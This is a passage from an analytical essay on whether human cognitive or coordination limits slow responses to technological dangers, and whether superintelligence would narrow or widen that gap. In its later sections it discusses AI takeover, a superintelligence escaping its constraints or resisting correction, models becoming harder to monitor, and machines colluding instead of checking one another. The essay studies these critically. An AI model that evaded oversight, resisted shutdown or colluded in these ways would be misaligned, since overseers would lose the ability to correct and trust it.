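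The share-market regulator, the SEC (2010), approved its new trading pauses on June 10, before the crash had been explained. City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* described it then as "still-unexplained". A pause works for much the same reason as the tortoise's shell in Ashby's comparison. It stops a fall of 10 percent in five minutes without anyone having to know the cause, and gives people time to think.

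Part of the delay in explaining the crash was also institutional. Regulators had to combine records from many exchanges because no single database held them. The SEC proposed one on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the commission adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved a plan for the database in November 2016. In September 2023, SEC commissioner Crenshaw said that its full implementation had "yet to be realized." A greater intellect could have searched the records faster, but it would still have had to get them from the exchanges.

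### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by more than 70 percent of websites, by some estimates. On October 21, 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The dates are unusually well documented because the PHP Foundation published its own account of the delay, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

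A developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024 while fixing something else. If a request ran out of memory at a particular moment, PHP could leave some data half-built and later use it as though it were complete. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team needed consensus to choose a fix, couldn't reach it, and feared releasing the wrong one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making process and its lack of resources. It says the team is now changing that process so that a majority can decide.

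The team also lacked some understanding, so this case doesn't clearly support the institutional view. In 2024 nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. On August 11, 2026, during a round of audits with AI tools, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Fixing the flaw became the top priority that day, and the release followed 71 days later. By the movement test, the response sped up when understanding improved.

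It isn't a clean test, because the Foundation had set up a second security team in May and hired people in July and September. The Foundation says nobody could have worked on the problem full time without its funding. AI had also added to the team's work. From July, the team went through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, and published 15 genuine flaws. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision.

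The release was rushed at the end because people who mostly wanted the same thing coordinated poorly. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, rumours spread, and the Foundation brought the release forward by a day. The Foundation also accuses another security firm, Chainguard, of shipping the fix early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it.

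A fix also has to be installed after it is published. Greig cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive one. Many run versions so old that the developers no longer support them.

It is hard to say how much harm the rush prevented, because a successful response and an exaggerated danger can look much the same afterwards. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17, four days before the fix. By October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left open, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

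### What the historical record leaves out

Counting these cases would not settle much, because writers on slow responses look for cases where people ignored a dated warning. A danger that nobody understood has no such warning, so it is easier to leave out, and sometimes nobody ever connects the harm with its cause.

Historical accounts can overstate how often poor agreement, rather than poor understanding, delayed the response to a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each delayed the response to 50 dangers, and that historians find a clear early warning in 90 percent of the agreement cases but only 20 percent of the understanding cases. If they write only about the cases with a warning, they will describe 45 failures of agreement and 10 of understanding, and conclude that agreement was the obstacle about four times out of five, although the true share is half. Correcting for this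 would require knowing the two percentages, and nobody does, because nobody knows how many dangers left no trace.

Quick responses drop out of the record because they don't make good stories about delay. The drug thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. On November 15, 1961, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected the drug, and the company withdrew it 11 days later. The danger to unborn children had gone unrecognized for four years, so this is about as strong a case for the cognitive view as history offers, although the company had brushed aside earlier reports of nerve damage. The United States escaped most of the harm without understanding that danger, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the drug regulator, would not approve the drug on the evidence she had.

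Dating a problem from its earliest warning also gives the critics too much credit. Somebody warns about nearly every new technology, and in hindsight the correct warnings stand out. An official who heard Henderson's warning about lead in 1925 had no sure way to tell him from people with groundless fears. It would be fairer to start from when most well-informed people were convinced, which for lead might be fifty years later.

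Groundless fears may be rarer than this suggests. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 supposed cases of regulators acting on a false alarm and judged that only four of the alarms were false. But most of the 88 were alarms that had persuaded somebody, so they are weak evidence about the warnings that officials heard and dismissed.

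Some of the delay in understanding past technologies was deliberate, which weakens any case for superintelligence that rests on that delay. For about forty years the lead industry paid for most of the research on lead and health. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that leaded petrol should stay on sale until somebody proved that it harmed the public, while his sponsors controlled most of the means of proving it. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe similar campaigns over tobacco, ozone and the climate in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product." When companies pay to keep a question open, a conflict of interests causes the long delay in understanding, even though it looks like a lack of knowledge.

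Greater intelligence might still help counter doubt spread by industry. A machine that could check the lead industry's studies in an afternoon, and that the public had reason to trust, would have made that doubt less convincing. But the industry could also have used a machine to produce plausible studies faster than anyone could check them. Which effect would be larger probably depends on who runs the machines and whether independent researchers can get the data.

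The greatest weakness of the historical test is that future change may be much faster. Suppose people need 2 years to understand a danger and another 12 to agree on a response and carry it out. If serious harm begins after 20 years, they cope with 6 years to spare. If it begins after 5 years, even instant understanding doesn't save them, but cutting the 12 years to 3 does. If it begins after 1 year, the 2 years of study are already too long, however well people cooperate. So even if agreement was usually the slow part in the past, understanding could be too slow as well in the future. The compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine would contain many dangers that people couldn't understand in time.

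The other stages may also get faster. Before 2020, the fastest development of a new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. Under pressure, companies and regulators developed one for COVID-19 in less than a year. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash came faster than people could have met to decide on it, because the exchange had agreed on it beforehand and a simple program carried it out. People can prepare for other fast dangers in the same way if they can say in advance what the warning sign will be. That is easy for a sharp fall in prices, but for a technology that nobody has invented yet, someone first has to work out what to watch for.

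## Whether building superintelligence would close the gap or widen it

Even if human cognitive limits are the binding constraint, at least for the fast and unfamiliar dangers of the coming years, that would not mean people should build a superintelligence, because it would itself be a new technology, and probably the most powerful one anyone had tried to manage.

This creates a dilemma for Good's argument. If people are too limited to manage new drugs, financial software and weapons, they may also be too limited to build and supervise something that outthinks them in every field. If they can supervise it, they have coped with the hardest case, and their limits can't be as severe as the argument requires. Good's proviso that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it doesn't solve this, because people would still need to tell a true explanation from a false one.

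There may be a way out of the dilemma, because supervising work can be much easier than doing it. A patient can choose a good surgeon without being able to operate, and a fairly small program can check a proof that no person could have found. So people who are too slow to solve their problems might still be able to supervise a machine that solves them. But they would need to check how a superintelligence will behave in situations nobody has met yet, including ones where it has far more power than it had in tests. Nobody knows how to write that down as a short formal statement. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee.

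### One hard problem instead of many

A better reply is that supervising a superintelligence may be harder than managing any other technology, but perhaps people would have to succeed only once. Without a superintelligence, they have to successfully manage each of a long series of dangerous technologies.

The chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of dangerous technologies, just as the chance of an attack grows with the number of people who could release a virus. The figures below are made up, assume the risks are independent, and count only disasters that people can't recover from.

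| Assumption | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| No superintelligence, 50 technologies at 2% each | 64% |
| One superintelligence at 20%, no danger afterwards | 20% |
| Ten generations of superintelligence at 20% each, no other danger | 89% |
| One superintelligence at 20%, then 200 technologies at 0.5% each | 71% |

The reply works very well under the assumptions in the first two rows. Someone facing 50 dangers, each with a 2 percent risk, should prefer a single gamble with a 20 percent risk, or even a 60 percent risk.

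The third row does not assume that people need to succeed only once. AI companies keep replacing their models, and each new one could go wrong in its own way. The first safe superintelligence might check its successors, but any flaw that people had missed in it could then pass to them. AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the company, warned in November that if AI builds its successors with too little supervision, it could improve faster than people can control it or adapt to it, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

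Every builder also has to use the method for making superintelligence safe. A company that learns to build a safe superintelligence can't stop a hurried rival from building an unsafe one, unless the builders agree on a standard or the owner of the first superintelligence has the power to stop everyone else. Agreeing on a standard is a coordination problem, and the alternative would give one owner enormous power.

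In the last row of the table, danger no longer ends once the machine exists. A superintelligence would speed up discovery, perhaps packing a century of progress into a decade. In this example, it makes each technology four times safer but brings four times as many, so the later risk stays almost the same and people gain almost nothing from taking the 20 percent gamble.

Still, having one problem has some advantages. Thousands of researchers can work on it at once, whereas nobody can do much about fifty technologies that don't exist yet. They can also practise on weaker models. How much this helps depends on whether the stronger model behaves like the weaker ones, which is hard to know before somebody builds it.

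### Problems that can't wait

Even a superintelligence that is safe at the first attempt might come too late for some problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave a problem to superintelligence if the problem arises early, needs long preparation, or can be settled only before anyone knows who will hold power. They are criticising a common view among people who expect superintelligence, that if AI is aligned, people can use it to solve all their other problems. They agree that this makes sense for some problems. There is limited point in searching for drugs by hand today if a machine will soon do it far faster.

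The main example MacAskill and Moorhouse give of a danger that could come before superintelligence is a seizure of power by people. A group plotting a coup might take over a country or an AI company with the help of AI that is capable but well short of superintelligent. The plotters would then control any superintelligence built later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI seizing power for itself, since a takeover is surely easier when the AI is helping people who already have some power.

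Other problems need years of preparation that a superintelligence might not be able to shorten much. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, and elected leaders serve for years at a time. If people are still in charge when superintelligence arrives, their decisions will depend partly on what they have already had time to learn. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act.

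Amodei also admits that for years nobody knew exactly what form AI's effects would take, which made good policies hard to design even for people who wanted them. Cognitive limits therefore constrain preparation too. One way around this is to agree in advance on a warning sign, as stock exchanges do when they set the price falls that will pause trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. People could agree today on what to do then, even without knowing when it will happen. But they could argue about whether AI had reached that point in a way they can't about a share price.

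Good advice can also go unused even when it arrives on time. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants who handled sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best AI models. A change of rules can fix that, but it is harder to change how politicians pick advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse say these choices depend a good deal on loyalty, acquaintance and shared ideology, even though impartial experts are already available.

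Their most interesting argument is that some deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the United States and China each promise to leave the other 20 percent of the world's power and resources if they win the race to superintelligence. Both might gladly sign beforehand, because most people would rather have a fifth for certain than a one-in-five chance of everything. For example, suppose one country has an 80 percent chance of winning, and a share $s$ is worth $\sqrt{s}$ to each country, so that the first fifth is worth nearly half as much as the whole.

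| | Value without a deal | Value with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Country with a 20% chance of winning | 0.200 | 0.537 |
| Country with an 80% chance of winning | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Winner, after the race | 1.000 | 0.894 |

The favourite also gains slightly from agreeing to share, but it would refuse if its chance of winning rose above about 81 percent. The opportunity for an agreement can therefore disappear well before anyone has won. A superintelligence can't restore that opportunity, because by then the winner has no selfish reason to share.

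The obvious weakness is that the winner may break the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that advanced AI will make binding promises easier, for example through automated "treaty bots" that enforce the terms and can be inspected by both countries. But AI might not be good enough to enforce an agreement until it is also good enough to decide the race, and by then one side may no longer want the deal.

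### Judging a far abler ruler

If people get a superintelligence and want its help in governing, they may not be able to tell whether it is doing the job well. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, published in April, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and asks what would happen if their minds were not comparable.

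Rost makes the case as favourable to the machine as he can. It at least tries to do what people ask. It has one limited job, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty, while human institutions keep all their other powers. They can suspend or replace it, and must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost then applies six tests:

| Test | What it asks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
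| Non-domination | Can people contest its decisions, even if it means well? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it leave to others what they can do themselves? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Accountability | Can anyone make it explain itself and face penalties? | Depends mainly on technical progress |
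| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |

Legislators already oversee central banks across a smaller gap. Most know less about money than central bankers do, but they can see the inflation rate, question the bankers and replace them. If the bank's published minutes are vague, the questioning still works. Rost thinks a superintelligence would weaken all these checks together, because each relies on overseers who can tell good performance from bad. If three independent checks each catch 70 percent of abuses, fewer than 3 percent of abuses get past all three, compared with 30 percent if the checks all fail in the same cases.

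The supervision dilemma also arises in the test for corrigibility. A machine able to escape its constraints stays correctable only if it wants to accept them or if its barriers hold however clever it is. Making it want to accept them is the alignment problem, and nobody has shown how to build such barriers. A machine too weak to escape would be easy to correct, but it wouldn't be the greatly superior mind that people wanted.

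How bad all this is depends on why people can't follow the machine's reasoning. If they only lack tools to see inside it, researchers may eventually build those tools. But Rost expects that people couldn't follow the reasoning even if they saw every step. He argues that a machine restricted to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth having. This seems too strong, since a machine could be far better than people at finding arguments that people can then check. Rost concedes that the verdict on legitimacy would change if better tools let people follow the reasoning.

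People could also judge the machine by its results, which works best when there are many of them. Being 95 percent confident that something fails less than once in 1,000 tries requires about 3,000 tries without a failure. A fleet of driverless cars can make 3,000 trips very quickly, but a machine that handled one nuclear crisis every ten years would need 30,000 years to reach that number. Rost adds that a ruler who understood the measures of success better than anyone else could also influence them. He suggests limiting such a machine to areas where people can assess outcomes, which would exclude many of the decisions people most want help with.

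The machine's limited job might expand. A legislature that sees it doing well has a good reason to give it more work, and each extension could be democratic. During a crisis, it might gain powers that nobody later takes back. Rome had some success with temporary rulers. Cincinnatus, appointed dictator in 458 BC for up to six months, dealt with the emergency and resigned after sixteen days. But he lived among people who were about as capable as he was and could punish him for staying.

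The tests may be biased against superintelligence, because they come from democratic theories in which citizens are expected to understand and challenge their rulers, and a ruler beyond their understanding seems bound to fail. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results, with central banks largely passing on accountability. This shows that a human institution can pass, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which Rost defines as far above its overseers. The more convincing answer is that the failure reveals an unstated assumption of the theories. A reader who cares only about good outcomes can reject the tests, but still needs a way to tell whether the outcomes are good.

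Several superintelligences could perhaps check one another, a case Rost mentions but leaves for separate study. People would then need to be able to tell whether the machines were checking one another or colluding.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and risky surgery rests on a calculation about life expectancy. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence might cure ageing, so that everybody faced the same risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be $1/0.0007$, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching the machine has a chance $x$ of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

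$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x < 97\%$$

If the machine raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the same reasoning would give $x < 1 - 40/60$, or about 33 percent.

The high threshold comes from much longer lives and has almost nothing to do with coping with technological change. Bostrom does expect a superintelligence to help people avoid war and counter new bioweapons, but his figure of 1,400 years doesn't depend on that. Leaving out the cure for ageing gives an estimate of what better management alone would be worth. On Bostrom's simplified assumption of a constant death rate, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 percent risk of death each year. If badly managed technology accounted for 0.2 percentage points of this, about 16 million deaths a year, and a superintelligence prevented all of them but did nothing else, the highest acceptable risk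 from building it would be $0.2/2.5$, or 8 percent.

This argument differs from Good's, and a person could accept it while thinking that people cope with technology quite well. It would also lose much of its urgency if somebody found a treatment for ageing without superintelligence, for example with narrower AI tools. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a considerably longer wait before building it.

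He then asks how long people should wait for safer methods while about 170,000 of them die every day. In a simple version of the model, people face a yearly death rate $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after it, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate $\rho$. The best moment to launch is when that risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + \rho}$$

If the risk starts at 50 percent, this gives:

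| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Waiting loses more lives than it saves when safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough when research is very fast. Bostrom also finds this pattern, with the best delay usually under ten years. He thinks safety research will go fastest once researchers can study the real system, so in many cases he recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full use.

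The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this attitude abhorrent. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations for later work, but counting them would probably change the answer. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that, if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

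Häggström also complains that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess about public opinion, but a believable one. Bostrom adjusts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives and their concern for relatives, but he has no term for wanting humanity to continue or to live in a world one can understand.

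The surgery comparison is weakest on consent. A patient agrees to an operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for everybody whether to build superintelligence. Häggström thinks unanimous consent is too much to ask, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. If anyone objects to the haste, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral perspective implies. The accusation is a little harsh, since Bostrom warns that the analysis doesn't by itself support particular policies. But he also writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting", and a hurried politician may read only the abstract.

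### Slowing the technology down

The gap between people and technology can also close if technology advances more slowly. In the next example, technology raises a certain number of serious issues each year and people settle as many as they can.

| | New issues a year | Issues settled a year | Change in the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Superintelligence doubles both | 20 | 12 | +8 |
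| It speeds up invention more | 40 | 12 | +28 |
| It speeds up the response more | 20 | 24 | −4 |
| People slow the technology instead | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If superintelligence doubled the speed of both invention and the response to it, the ratio between them would stay the same, but unsettled issues would pile up twice as fast. Superintelligence would close the gap only if it helped with the response much more than with invention. There is some reason to fear the opposite, because the response usually requires people to agree and invention often doesn't.

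Slowing down has the great advantage that nobody has to understand a mind more capable than their own. But if the delayed technology is a cure, people die waiting for it, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause on AI could make things worse. Research might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, and some parties to an agreement might cheat. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one that was needed. Computers would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. Enforcement could require so much surveillance that it pushed countries towards totalitarian rule.

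Most of these are failures of coordination or institutions, which suggests that a general slowdown needs what critics say people lack. Building superintelligence safely in a race needs it too, and the participants also have to solve an unsolved technical problem. If they can't agree to slow down, they are unlikely to agree on adequate safety standards while they speed up.

People can slow some developments without slowing everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that, for now, nobody sends probes to settle space beyond the Solar System without wide approval. People would give up very little by waiting, and they would have time to think about the question with the help of better AI. Slowing a technology that is already profitable would be much harder.

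OpenAI has proposed another kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that there is reason to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Downes (2026) reports that these limits would evolve, and that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. He calls this a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because an evolving limit might rise as fast as the models improve. But a limit relative to people does address the right quantity, because it would allow more capable AI as people, with their tools, became more capable. Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and that judgement gets harder with each threshold.

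### The dispute over handing over decisions

A superintelligent adviser has to wait for people to read its advice, so people will be constantly tempted to let it make the decisions itself. In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether people should let it.

On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that, according to unnamed sources, some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, withholding control from AI becomes irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better than anyone at curing disease or preventing disasters. Supporters compare handing over authority to giving up driving once driverless cars are safer. Mills quoted Amodei's remark from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical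 cases, we really want to turn it over", and also his view that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against a handover, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro reports that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

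Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd to suggest" that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI by itself. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with the criticism. Axios stood by its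 original report.

Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects to the whole project of replacing people with machines on the grounds that "no one voted for this", an objection that would apply equally to Anthropic's rivals.

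Many people who expect humans to hand control to AI don't seem to want that outcome. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, described in a lecture a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. He said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", and urged his audience to reject it, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large laboratory who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. If he is right, laboratories that decide to build superintelligence are also deciding whether people stay in charge.

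These leaders compete for customers and political favour, so their words are weak evidence of what they will do. Their stated positions are fairly close. All of them reject government by AI while selling systems that do more and more work alone. Amodei's line between governing and doing a task is hard to maintain. Designing a drug is a task, and a regulator can still refuse to approve it. But if AI also runs the trial, writes the application and advises the regulator, people may have handed over the decision without voting to do so. Each step could be sensible, as when Rost's legislature keeps extending a successful machine's job.

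The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this kind of outcome more than killer robots. In comments that Castro quotes, he says within five, ten or twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore", because the systems that control finance, politics and science will be far beyond their understanding. Such a world might be well run, with safer technology than today's and its diseases cured, even though its people understood less of what governed their lives than any generation before them.
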